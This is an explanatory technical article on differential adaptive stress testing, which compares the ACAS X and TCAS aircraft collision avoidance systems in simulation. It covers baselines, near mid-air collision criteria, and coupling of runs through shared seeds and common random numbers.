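# Differential stress testing: finding where a new system fails and the old one succeeds

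## Two collision avoidance systems and four possible outcomes

Differential stress testing compares two systems in simulation, usually a new system and the older one it would replace. A search program runs both through the same situation thousands of times, varying the random events in each run, and looks for a case that the old system handles and the new one does not. The main published example compares TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which large airliners carry in the United States and many other countries, with a prototype of its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X).

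In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues describe two simulated aircraft that approach each other in altitude, one climbing and the other descending, each at more than 70 feet per second. With ACAS X on board, both crews are told to level off, but the aircraft cross in altitude before they can comply. ACAS X then strengthens both instructions without reversing them, which leads the aircraft back towards each other, and at 40 seconds they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. With TCAS on board, the crews receive no instruction and the aircraft never come that close.

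### What the two systems do

Both systems are the last layer of protection against a mid-air collision, after airspace design and air traffic control. They track nearby aircraft by querying their transponders, radio devices that reply with an identity and an altitude. An approaching aircraft first triggers a traffic alert, which prompts the crew to look for it. If the danger grows, the system issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to keep or change the vertical rate. An RA may tell the pilot not to climb, not to descend, to hold the current rate, or to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. A later RA can increase the required climb or descent rate to 2,500 feet per minute. RAs typically come 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. When both aircraft carry a system, the units exchange messages so that the two crews do not manoeuvre in the same direction.

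Collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led the United States to require collision avoidance systems on large aircraft, and TCAS came into wide use in the mid-1990s. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) credit TCAS with an important part in the safety gains since then. They write that it needed a successor because its design relied on assumptions about traffic density and aircraft performance that held in the 1990s. As traffic grew, crews received more and more unnecessary alerts, especially near busy airports.

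Repairing TCAS was slow because a change to one rule can alter collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. In 2002 a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's order to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The magazine Aerospace America reported that engineers needed nearly 15 years to prove a fairly minor correction safe and get it past the regulators. A new version of the ACAS X logic took 10 to 15 minutes to compute on a desktop PC, but that time doesn't include validation. Katz and colleagues report that tuning ACAS X took 15 months of alternating between simulation and adjustment.

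ACAS Xa is the member of the ACAS X family that replaces TCAS on airliners. RTCA, the American body that writes standards for aviation electronics, accepted it on 20 September 2018 (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018, *Adaptive Stress Testing*). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped taking new applications for TCAS equipment approvals in March 2022, though airlines could still fly with either system, according to a presentation at a workshop for manufacturers (Maggard, 2023, *Collision Avoidance Systems*). FlightGlobal reported that both American and European regulators had acted to permit ACAS X by early 2026. According to The Air Current, US accident investigators recommended for the first time that the FAA make ACAS X mandatory in their final report on the January 2025 collision near Washington, D.C.

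### Rules on one side, a table on the other

TCAS follows a long series of if-then rules. It assumes both aircraft will continue in straight lines at constant speed and estimates when they will be closest. If the time and the projected distance fall below set thresholds, it chooses an RA. It first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot, and takes the direction that leaves more vertical room. It then checks the advisories in that direction and issues the weakest one that gives the required separation. For example, suppose the direction is down and the required separation is 400 feet. If "do not climb" would leave less than 400 feet and a descent at 1,500 feet per minute would leave more, TCAS tells the crew to descend at 1,500 rather than 2,500. Many further rules deal with poor tracking data, reversals and other complications.

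In ACAS X a large table of numbers takes the place of most of these rules. Its designers described the encounter by five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the time until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated, and the advisory currently in force. They then set costs, a very large one for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA. A technique called dynamic programming turns these into a cost for each possible advisory in each state, starting at the moment of closest approach and working backwards in time:

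C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min C(s′, a′)

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the aircraft will next be in state s′. The sum runs over all next states, and the last term is the cost of the best advisory a′ available in s′. That cost is already known because the computation goes backwards. The probabilities account for the other aircraft's random movements and the pilot's uncertain delay, whereas TCAS assumes that the aircraft flies in a straight line and that the delay is fixed.

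In flight, ACAS X only has to look up values in a table. Because its sensors do not give an exact state, it averages the table entries over the states the aircraft might be in, weighted by probability. It then adds penalties for special circumstances such as low altitude and issues the advisory with the lowest total. As a result, when the other aircraft is still some distance away, at nearly the same altitude, and could end up above or below, ACAS X often issues no advisory until the situation becomes clearer.

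In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve counts 744 pages of state charts in the TCAS standard. The ACAS Xa standard has 489 pages of algorithms plus 80 megabytes of tables, and it omits the probability model and costs that the designers used to compute those tables. A tester will not find the weak spots of ACAS X by reading the two standards side by side. Running the two systems side by side is much easier, since they choose from the same set of vertical advisories and the FAA supplied both to Lee and colleagues as compiled programs with identical inputs and outputs. In service ACAS Xa can also use satellite-based position reports, but in these simulations both systems received the same noise-free transponder measurements.

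### Simulating an encounter

An encounter is one simulated episode from start to finish. It counts as a failure if the two aircraft have a near mid-air collision (NMAC), meaning they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs would be an actual collision. NMACs are still more convenient to measure than collisions, because a simulator can treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape.

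Realistic encounters are generated by an encounter model, which is a probabilistic model of how aircraft move when they are near each other. Lee and colleagues used the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Aircraft Encounter Model, which researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory fitted to a large body of radar data from US airspace. It is called "correlated" because an air traffic controller who speaks to both crews links their movements, so the model generates the two paths together. Models of this type usually have one part that draws a starting situation and another that moves it forward step by step. They preserve dependencies in the data, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. In the collision avoidance simulator, the model supplies the initial positions, speeds and headings, and then what the pilots do of their own accord each second.

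Once an RA arrives, a separate pilot model takes over vertical control. The simulated pilot always obeys, five seconds after a first RA and three seconds after any later one. This delay matters a lot at high vertical rates. An aircraft descending at 70 feet per second loses 350 feet before the pilot reacts. Levelling off at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the response assumed in these models, then takes almost nine seconds and another 300 feet. Two aircraft converging like this use up about 1,300 feet of vertical separation before both are level, which is roughly the problem in the encounter at the start of this section.

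Real pilots vary far more in how they respond. In Stroeve's simulations, pilot behaviour affected the risk of an NMAC much more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. In one ACAS Xa encounter, a crew that ignored its RA had 450 feet of vertical separation from the other aircraft, while a crew that obeyed slowly had an NMAC. Comparing the systems with perfectly obedient pilots isolates their logic but leaves out the largest source of risk.

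### Four outcomes

Running ACAS X and TCAS in the same encounter gives four possible outcomes. The search looks for failures of ACAS X, the system under test, and uses TCAS as the baseline.

| | TCAS avoids an NMAC | TCAS has an NMAC |
|---|---|---|
| **ACAS X avoids an NMAC** | Both succeed | Old-only failure |
| **ACAS X has an NMAC** | New-only failure | Both fail |

Average failure rates don't determine how often each outcome in the table occurs. If B is the share of encounters in which both systems fail, N the share of new-only failures and O the share of old-only failures, then ACAS X fails at a rate of B + N and TCAS at a rate of B + O, a difference of N − O. Suppose that in a million encounters TCAS fails 200 times and ACAS X 160 times. These totals are consistent with 40 old-only failures and no new-only failures, in which case the upgrade only removes failures. They are also consistent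 with 200 old-only failures and 160 new-only failures, in which case the two systems have no failures in common.

The split matters even though ACAS X is safer on average. On the encounter sets that Lee and colleagues report, its NMAC probability is 17 to 54 percent below that of TCAS. On those figures, someone who only wants the fewest collisions should choose ACAS X whatever N is. But the average depends on how often the encounter model produces each type of situation. If the new-only failures cluster in, say, steep climbs, and real traffic contains more steep climbs than the model does, the advantage shrinks and could even reverse. Designers can't see this risk from the average alone, but they can use a set of new-only failures to identify which assumptions to check.

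New-only failures are also the ones most worth trying to fix. When both systems fail, the failure may have been unavoidable, but when only ACAS X fails, a safe outcome was possible from the same starting situation, with the same kind of equipment and equally slow pilots. This doesn't mean the TCAS logic was better. In the encounter described earlier, TCAS issued no RA and the aircraft happened to miss each other. Fixes also have drawbacks, because an earlier alert that prevents a failure in one rare encounter may cause needless alerts in thousands of ordinary ones.

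### Searching for failures with an adversary

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for failures of a single system. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) applied it to a prototype collision avoidance system and searched for the most likely path to an NMAC. The system runs in a simulator against an adversary, which is a reinforcement learning program. At each step the adversary chooses the disturbances, which are the simulator's random influences. In the aircraft case these are the pilots' own manoeuvres. The simulator then moves forward one second and returns a reward. When the encounter ends, the adversary starts again from the same situation, and over thousands of attempts it concentrates on the choices that have earned the highest rewards. The adversary doesn't need access to the system's internals, so AST also works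 on a system supplied as a compiled program.

The adversary earns reward for causing a failure and for using likely disturbances. An encounter that ends without a failure brings a penalty that grows with the miss distance, and each step brings a larger penalty the less probable its disturbance is. Without the penalty for improbable disturbances, the search would find many implausible failures. As Lee and colleagues point out, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and a crash like that reveals little about the car you are testing. Random sampling also draws disturbances according to their likelihood, but it is very slow when failures are rare. In a comparison on 100 encounters with equal computing time, AST found more NMACs the longer it ran, and random sampling found none.

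### Where the comparison comes from

The idea of finding faults by comparing implementations comes from software testing. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker Digital fed machine-generated C programs to several compilers, which translate source code into something a computer can run. Nobody knows the right output for a random program, and working it out by hand takes a lot of work. But if one compiler gives a different result from the others, there may be a bug, and a person needs to look only at those cases.

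Digital's testers only wanted to find bugs in their own compilers, so their software discarded any test that crashed a rival compiler. McKeeman also proposed using differential testing when replacing an old compiler with a new one. It would flag every result that differed from the old compiler's, whether or not the new result was correct.

The baseline in collision avoidance is used to identify the failures that an upgrade would introduce. It is not needed to recognise a failure, because the simulator can measure whether an NMAC took place. In 2018 Lee and colleagues added this comparison to AST and called the result differential adaptive stress testing (DAST). One adversary drives two simulators at once, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and receives the highest reward when ACAS X has an NMAC and TCAS does not. Collecting the failures of ACAS X first and replaying each of them with TCAS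 would be simpler, but much of that search would go to encounters in which TCAS fails as well.

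## Choosing the baseline and defining failure

Whether an ACAS X failure counts as new-only depends on the baseline. Lee and colleagues chose TCAS. Other testers' baselines have included no system, a differently tuned copy of the system being tested, and a second agent trained alongside it.

### The system already in service

Airlines would keep flying TCAS if ACAS X did not replace it, so the replacement would introduce any failure that occurs with ACAS X but not with TCAS. Lee and colleagues suggest the same comparison for choosing between two candidate designs and for checking a new version of a system against the previous one.

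Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, compared two versions of TCAS in this way, but by random sampling. They simulated 500,000 encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory model with each version. Version 7.1 changed the rules for reversing an advisory between climb and descend. It also replaced the spoken instruction to adjust vertical speed, which some pilots had obeyed in the wrong direction, with an instruction to level off. When both pilots followed their RAs, 0.67 NMACs per billion flight hours happened only with 7.1, and 11.8 only with 7.0. When one pilot ignored the RA, the rates were 6.3 and 187. (The accompanying text gives the ratio of these last two rates as 3.7, but it is about 30.) In the first case, comparing only overall NMAC rates would have shown a drop of about 11 per billion flight hours, but not the 0.67 per billion that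 were new with 7.1.

The version of the old system used as the baseline also matters. TCAS 7.0 sometimes failed to reverse an advisory after changes in the encounter had made it wrong. That happened at Überlingen and in a near collision over Japan in 2001, when a reversal might have prompted the crews to avoid each other. Lee and colleagues used TCAS 7.1 as the baseline for ACAS X. If they had used 7.0, they could have missed a similar flaw in the new system, because 7.0 would have failed in many of the same encounters.

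### No system at all

A tester can also ask what would have happened if neither aircraft had carried a collision avoidance system. Safety studies in aviation usually report this comparison as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(NMAC | encounter, with the system) / P(NMAC | encounter, without it)

A risk ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio of 0 means it prevents every NMAC. In the simulations by Espindle and colleagues, about 3,100 encounters in a million ended in an NMAC without TCAS. With version 7.0 on both aircraft and pilots who followed its advisories, the risk ratio was 1.61 percent, or about 50 NMACs per million encounters.

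About 40 of those 50 are unresolved, meaning that the NMAC happens with or without TCAS. The other 10 or so are induced, meaning that they happen only with TCAS, because its advisories steered the aircraft toward each other. The risk ratio is the sum of the two parts, 1.30 percent unresolved and 0.31 percent induced. Against an empty baseline, induced NMACs are new-only failures, and unresolved NMACs are cases where both fail. If one pilot ignores the RA, the ratio rises to 9.85 percent, of which 4.49 percent is induced.

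An empty baseline, with no system running, isolates the harm that a system does by intervening. For example, TCAS issued no RA in the ACAS X encounter at the start of the previous section, so the TCAS run was in effect a run without any system, and the ACAS X failure was induced. But an empty baseline is poorly suited to evaluating an upgrade. If two aircraft would collide on their own, and TCAS saves them but ACAS X does not, the encounter is a new-only failure when TCAS is the baseline. With an empty baseline, it is classed as unresolved, along with encounters that no system could have saved.

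The risk ratio also depends on the encounter model. When one pilot ignores the RA, TCAS 7.0 has a ratio of 9.85 percent on the American model and 23.1 percent on the European one. Aircraft in the European model climb and descend more, and TCAS performs worse in those encounters because it has to estimate the other aircraft's vertical rate from its reported altitudes. The ratio doesn't account for how often encounters happen. They were about seven times as frequent per flight hour in American airspace, so the lower American ratio doesn't mean fewer NMACs there.

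### The same system with different settings

Testers of self-driving cars often have no older system to compare with, and they encounter many unavoidable crashes, such as when another car swerves across with no room left. In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) used the system as its own baseline. They tested an industrial partner's path planner, which lists possible paths, adds up weighted penalties for each (for hard acceleration, for example) and follows the path with the lowest total. They counted a collision as avoidable if the same planner with different weights got through the same scenario without one.

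A sequential search for avoidable collisions first looks for a collision and then for weights that avoid it, while a combined search looks for the scenario and the weights at the same time. In a comparison, the combined search found more avoidable collisions, even where the sequential search found none, because the sequential search can settle on a collision so severe that no weights would avoid it. DAST searches both systems at once for the same reason.

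Both searches need a way to score candidates. In *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, Calò, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly alters and recombines the best. Each candidate pairs a scenario with alternative weights for the planner. The algorithm favours candidates for which the planner's run is much more dangerous with the original weights than with the alternative ones, and for which the two sets of weights differ little. A small change in the weights that prevents a crash suggests a repair, but it may be a bad one, since weights that avoid one collision often don't prevent others. In later work they therefore searched for weights that prevent several collisions at once.

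The alternative planner is not a candidate for release, and nobody has shown that it is safer overall. An avoidable collision shows that the planner's settings matter in that scenario, not that an upgrade made something worse. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, add that the method assumes the system is correct apart from poor settings. If the car crashes because it failed to detect a truck, there may be no choice of path weights that prevents the crash, in which case the search will drop it. The definition also depends on the design of one planner, so it doesn't transfer easily to systems without path weights.

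### A second trained agent

The last option is to train the baseline. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, did this to generate training environments, with a method they call PAIRED. It has three learners. An adversary builds an environment, for instance a maze, by choosing where to put the agent, the goal and the walls. The protagonist, which is the agent that the researchers want to train, then tries to solve it, and so does a second agent called the antagonist. The adversary's reward is the protagonist's regret:

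regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

U is the total reward an agent collects in that environment. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase the regret, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

Minimax training, the usual alternative, rewards the adversary only for a low protagonist score, so the adversary does best by walling off the goal. Under PAIRED, the adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, since both agents fail it equally. In a test on a simulated robot, a minimax adversary that could push on the robot's joints at full strength drove the agent's reward to zero for the rest of training. On a hand-designed labyrinth that none of the agents had trained on, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40 percent of trials, minimax agents in 10 percent, and agents trained on random mazes in none. Because agents get more reward for finishing quickly, the adversary gains most from the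 easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. The same tendency would help a tester, since simple failures are easier to diagnose.

Strictly, regret compares a decision with the best possible one, and under this definition minimizing worst-case regret comes with a guarantee. Suppose that every outcome is either a success or a failure, that the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of rewards within either group, and that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Then the policy with the smallest worst-case regret also succeeds wherever success is possible. This is because a policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret at least as large as the gap, while a policy that succeeds wherever possible never has a regret larger than the spread within a group.

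PAIRED uses what the antagonist has learned so far as the baseline, instead of the best possible decision. If neither agent can solve a maze yet, the adversary gets no reward for it, even if a route to the goal exists.

### Failures that both systems share

With all four baselines, as with TCAS, the baseline's success shows that the encounter was survivable. If the baseline also fails, the encounter may have been unsurvivable, or both systems may have the same weakness. A differential search discards the encounter in either case.

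For example, suppose one aircraft flies level while another descends towards it at 50 feet per second and would reach the same altitude at the moment of closest approach. Only the descending aircraft receives an RA, which tells the pilot to level off. With the same pilot model as before, the descent starts to slow after five seconds, at about 8 feet per second squared. After t seconds of levelling off, the aircraft is ½ × 8 × t² = 4t² feet higher than it would otherwise have been. A separation of 100 feet takes five seconds of levelling off after the five-second delay, so the RA has to come at least 10 seconds before closest approach.

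Suppose ACAS X issues a resolution advisory (RA) 9 seconds before closest approach and TCAS issues the same RA 8 seconds before. The separation is 64 feet with ACAS X and 36 feet with TCAS, and both are near mid-air collisions (NMACs). The search discards the encounter because both systems fail, although the same RA 11 seconds before closest approach would have left 144 feet.

Lee and colleagues searched for failures of ACAS X alone in encounters between three aircraft and found a weakness that TCAS may share. The units agree in pairs on which aircraft climbs and which descends. In rare cases, all three aircraft receive conflicting messages from the other two. Each is then told to keep the same vertical rate, and they converge without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem, and both the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working on it. If TCAS fails in the same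 encounters, a differential search against TCAS is not designed to return them. This is a good argument for also searching for failures of the new system alone.

Testers can also replace the second system with a more demanding reference. For cars, this may be a calculation of whether a crash was physically avoidable, a model of a careful human driver, or a challenger trained from test data. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) treats a collision as avoidable if, at some point in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of room to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. At 20 metres per second, stopping takes about 32 metres of clear road, given the assumed braking and a 1.5-metre safety margin. The paper calls avoidability in this sense only weak evidence of a fault that engineers could correct.

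An idealized baseline filters out fewer failures than an ordinary one. In *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), an ideal vehicle that acted about two seconds before impact could have avoided more than 90 percent of the generated accidents. A tester using such a baseline therefore sees many failures that an ordinary baseline would share, but can't replace the new system with an ideal vehicle.

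The constants in such a rule also affect which failures count as valid. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) count a crash as valid only if the other car kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. Their formula assumes that the car under test reacts within 0.2 seconds, which gives a safe distance of 11 metres for two cars travelling at 30 metres per second. A reaction time of one second would give 35 metres and make some of the valid failures invalid.

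### How close counts as a failure

The comparison also depends on where the tester draws the line between failure and success. Suppose the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally, 99 feet apart vertically with ACAS X and 101 feet apart with TCAS. With a hard limit of 100 feet, that is a new-only failure. In the example above, an RA that comes one twentieth of a second later would produce this 2-foot difference, but the simulator advances in steps of a full second. Lee and colleagues also do not distinguish degrees of failure, so a pass at 5 feet counts the same as one at 99.

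Two feet is also far smaller than the errors of real altimeters. Stroeve puts the standard deviation of two aircraft's combined altitude error at 76 feet. If that error is normally distributed and adds to the simulated separation, a simulated separation of 99 feet is a real NMAC about 50 percent of the time, and one of 101 feet about 49 percent. At 300 feet, the chance falls to about 0.4 percent.

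A tester can therefore require a margin, for instance by counting the baseline as successful only if it keeps the aircraft 300 feet apart. This excludes the 99-and-101 case, and the remaining cases are much more likely to reflect a real difference between the systems. It also excludes some real differences, such as a pass at 20 feet with ACAS X and 250 with TCAS. Those encounters belong in a separate category, since the baseline did not fail in them.

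A hard limit also misses cases where the new system reduces separation without crossing the limit. Espindle and colleagues plotted the vertical miss distance under both versions of TCAS for encounters in which one pilot ignored the RA. Version 7.1 increased the distance in 91 percent of the encounters where it changed. In most of the others, the distance shrank but stayed above 100 feet. An upgrade that reduces the distance from 900 feet to 150 produces no new-only failure, but an engineer would want to know why it shrank. The planner tests by Calò and colleagues avoid this problem because they compare how dangerous the two runs are.

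No fixed margin covers every case, because a small sensor error can change the advisory. Stroeve simulated an ACAS Xa encounter in which only one pilot responded. Without sensor errors, the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart vertically. With small errors, ACAS Xa advised that pilot to descend faster when it should have reversed the advisory to a climb, which led to an NMAC. Lee and colleagues used noise-free sensors, so a careful tester would rerun each new-only failure many times with sensor errors and check how often each system fails.

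Validation studies have usually added the altitude error to the final miss distance after the simulation, which takes less computation than simulating it throughout the encounter. But Stroeve found that this underestimates the probability of a near mid-air collision, and by more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. In encounters with horizontal turns, simulating the errors throughout gave an estimate 63 percent higher for ACAS Xa and 5.6 percent higher for TCAS. Adding the error afterwards therefore makes ACAS Xa look better relative to TCAS than it is.

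## Running both systems in the same encounter

To call a failure new-only, a tester has to run ACAS X and TCAS in the same encounter. Both runs can begin with the same positions, speeds and headings, but keeping the encounter the same gets harder once the two systems give different advice, because the aircraft then fly different paths and the simulated pilots face different situations.

### Two copies and one seed

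Lee and colleagues ran two copies of their simulator, identical except that both aircraft carry ACAS X in one and TCAS in the other. This compares full adoption of ACAS X with no adoption. Airlines switch gradually, so a tester may also want to simulate mixed pairs, in which each aircraft carries a different system. When Espindle and colleagues simulated mixed pairs for the two versions of TCAS, the risk ratio was 1.60 percent, between 1.61 percent for two old units and 1.59 percent for two new ones.

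A simulator gets its random events from a pseudorandom number generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same sequence. One attempt at an encounter goes like this:

1. Both copies start from the same initial state, which the encounter model draws once and the search then keeps.
2. The search program picks a seed and gives it to both copies.
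3. Each copy resets its generator with that seed, draws the pilots' manoeuvres for the next second and moves the aircraft forward.
4. Each copy returns three values: how likely the drawn manoeuvres were, whether an NMAC has occurred, and the miss distance.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with a new seed each second until both copies have ended.

A copy ends at an NMAC or after 50 steps. If the ACAS X copy has an NMAC at second 40, it stays in that state and earns no further reward while the TCAS copy continues. The failure is not new-only unless TCAS also avoids an NMAC during the last ten seconds.

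The pair takes a seed and returns some numbers, just as a single simulator does, so Lee and colleagues could reuse the search program from AST without changing it. Running the second copy doubled the search time, to three hours per encounter on a single processor.

### Why the search picks seeds

A search needs to go back to promising moments and try something else from there. The usual method is to save the simulator's state and reload it later, but this simulator can't read or set the memory of the compiled ACAS X and TCAS programs. That memory matters because both systems estimate the other aircraft's vertical rate from a history of altitude reports, so two moments with the aircraft in exactly the same places can lead to different RAs.

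Seeds get around this. If the simulator restarts and receives the same 25 seeds in the same order, it reaches the same state at second 25, including whatever is hidden inside the compiled programs, so the list of seeds can stand in for the state. This adds no computation, because the search program starts every attempt from the beginning anyway. The list is also a complete record of any failure found. Large simulators often consist of many components that each keep their own state, and using seeds avoids having to collect it all in one place.

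The drawback is that neighbouring seeds, such as 1,000 and 1,001, produce unrelated manoeuvres, so the search can't take a turn that nearly caused an NMAC and make it slightly tighter. It can only try another seed. The method also depends on every random event in the simulator coming from the seeded generator. If one component has its own source of randomness, the same list of seeds will lead to a different encounter the next time.

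### Where the runs separate

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, only the pilots' own manoeuvres are random. The two runs are identical as long as both systems give the same advice at the same times. So every new-only failure has a first second when the systems' advice differed, and that is a good place to start reading it. The flight paths usually separate a little later, because of the pilot's five-second delay.

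After that, each copy draws manoeuvres from its own state, so the same seed can produce different manoeuvres. Testers often want this, because the pilots act differently when their situations differ. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes the model that generates the manoeuvres. In that model, an aircraft within 400 feet per minute of level flight is set to exactly level. Otherwise, the simulator picks a new vertical rate within the current range with a probability of about 5 percent each second. Suppose ACAS X has made a pilot level off and has then cleared the advisory, while the same pilot in the TCAS copy is still climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. The same random number can make the climbing pilot slow to 1,200 feet per minute and leave the level pilot level.

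The runs can also separate for a bad reason, when a random number meant for one pilot goes to the other.

### A ten-second example

Take a simplified simulator that makes all its draws from one generator, seeded once at the start. Each second it draws one number for pilot 1's vertical rate and then one for pilot 2's. A pilot who is obeying an RA needs no draw, because the response is fixed. At the start of second 3, ACAS X issues an RA to pilot 1, and TCAS issues none. Pilot 1 flies on for five seconds and begins to obey at second 8. This is how the two copies use the sequence of random numbers:

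| Second | ACAS X copy, pilot 1 | ACAS X copy, pilot 2 | TCAS copy, pilot 1 | TCAS copy, pilot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13th | 14th | 13th | 14th |
| 8 | none | 15th | 15th | 16th |
| 9 | none | 16th | 17th | 18th |
| 10 | none | 17th | 19th | 20th |

Pilot 2 received no RA in either copy, yet from second 8 onwards pilot 2's random numbers differ between the copies. Suppose pilot 1 is the lower of the two and the 15th number makes whichever pilot gets it descend. In the ACAS X copy, pilot 2 gets it and descends onto the aircraft below, while in the TCAS copy, pilot 1 gets it and descends out of the way. The encounter could then end in an NMAC with ACAS X but not with TCAS, even if the RA was sensible.

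Resetting the generator every second, as Lee and colleagues do, limits how long the random numbers stay out of step. They are still out of step while pilot 1 obeys the RA, because pilot 2 gets the first number of each second in one copy and the second number in the other. They line up again as soon as both pilots are flying freely, whereas with a single seed they would stay out of step for the rest of the run. A simulator can avoid this mismatch by always drawing a number for both pilots and discarding the one it doesn't need. Other mismatches are still possible. For example, under the encounter model's procedure, a climbing aircraft can need an extra draw that a level one never does.

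Epidemiologists have run into the same problem when comparing simulated epidemics with and without a vaccine. In *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026), Buffalo, Pearson and Klein give the example of a person whom the vaccine saves from infection. The simulator no longer draws an incubation time for that person, so the next person gets the random number that would have been used for it. This may change whether the next person falls ill, for reasons unrelated to the vaccine.

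### Giving each source of chance its own numbers

The standard remedy is to use common random numbers, which means that each random event gets the same number in both runs. The simplest way is to give each source of randomness its own random number generator, such as one for pilot 1's vertical rate and another for pilot 2's. In the example, pilot 2 would then receive the eighth number from the second generator at second 8 of both runs, whatever pilot 1 does.

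Separate generators are not quite enough. Pilot 1 draws nothing from seconds 8 to 10 in the ACAS X copy, so at second 11 that pilot's generator is three numbers behind its twin in the TCAS copy. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, solve this by moving every generator, at each time step, to a position that depends only on the time. They also allow only one request to each generator per step. Buffalo and colleagues go further and drop the sequence altogether. They compute each number directly from the seed and a label for the event:

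u = g(seed, event)

Here g is a fixed scrambling function, and the event might be "aircraft 2, vertical rate, second 8". Draws are not taken in order from a shared sequence, so one draw cannot shift another. Two generators are suited to this. One is about 5 percent faster than a common conventional generator and the other takes about twice as long, excluding the time to build the labels.

The modeller still has to decide what counts as the same event. Suppose an RA delays aircraft 2 by four seconds on its way to a planned turn. Aircraft 2 gets the same number in both copies at the same second if the label contains the time, or at the same place if the label contains the point on the route. Buffalo and colleagues argue that no program can make this choice, because it determines what "all else equal" means. Their one firm rule is that the label must not contain anything the systems influence,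 such as the count of RAs so far, or the numbers will drift apart again.

Matching the random numbers also reduces the number of encounters needed to compare average failure rates. If each encounter scores 1 for a new-only failure, −1 for an old-only failure and 0 otherwise, the mean score is N − O, the difference between the two failure rates, and the variance per encounter is N + O − (N − O)². In the earlier example of 200 TCAS failures and 160 ACAS X failures per million encounters, the variance is about 0.00004 if there are 40 old-only failures and no new-only ones. It is about 0.00036 if the two systems have no failures in common, so the tester would need nine times as many encounters for the same precision. Unrelated random numbers would produce roughly this larger variance if failures depended mostly on chance. Klein and colleagues found savings of more than tenfold in some of their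 disease models. When the numbers are badly misaligned, though, reusing a seed can make the comparison noisier than independent runs.

### Luck that a search can exploit

Random numbers that are out of step between the two runs do much more harm to a differential search than to a comparison of averages. Each run is still a fair sample from the encounter model, so the two average failure rates remain correct. But the comparison within a single pair is no longer valid, and a differential search relies on that comparison to find new-only failures.

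Suppose that 1 run in 100 from a certain starting situation ends in an NMAC, whichever system is on board. If the two copies of the encounter use unrelated random numbers, the chance that the ACAS X copy fails and the TCAS copy doesn't is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1 percent. In 3,000 attempts, the number Lee and colleagues gave each encounter, a tester would expect about 30 of these new-only failures even though the systems are equally good. Random sampling would also produce about 30 old-only failures, and the two would cancel. A search rewarded for new-only failures would instead concentrate on the random seeds that happen to produce them.

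An analyst can measure how much a case depended on luck by keeping the seeds up to the first second at which the systems advised differently, then continuing from there many times with fresh random numbers. If ACAS X has an NMAC in 300 of 1,000 continuations and TCAS in 5, the difference comes from the systems. Counts of 6 and 5 would mean the search found a coincidence.

### Three ways to hold the encounter fixed

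Sharing seeds is one of several ways to couple two runs. The methods differ in what they keep the same across the runs, and so in what the comparison can show.

| Coupling | What both runs share | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shared seeds | The random numbers; each copy turns them into manoeuvres according to its own state | With the same luck, how does the encounter unfold under each system? |
| Replay | The manoeuvres themselves | Would the baseline have survived exactly these manoeuvres? |
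| Reacting environment | The rules by which other people respond | What happens when pilots adjust to what each system does? |

Espindle and colleagues used replay to compare the two versions of TCAS. They fixed the pilots' intended manoeuvres in advance, so chance differences in those manoeuvres could not favour either version. Most encounters had the same miss distance under both versions.

But a manoeuvre that is reasonable in one run may be absurd in the other. Suppose the recording has pilot 2 turning left at second 20. With ACAS X the other aircraft is far to the right by then, but with TCAS it is close on the left, where a pilot could see it and wouldn't turn into it. The replay would produce an NMAC under TCAS that real crews would have avoided.

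If the manoeuvres come from a search against ACAS X, the error instead favours TCAS. The search times them so that two particular flight paths end in an NMAC, and almost any other pair of paths would avoid it. TCAS may therefore succeed only because its aircraft follow different paths. One test is to replay the manoeuvres with ACAS X again but delay its first RA by a second. If the NMAC disappears, the success of TCAS with the same manoeuvres is weak evidence that its logic is better.

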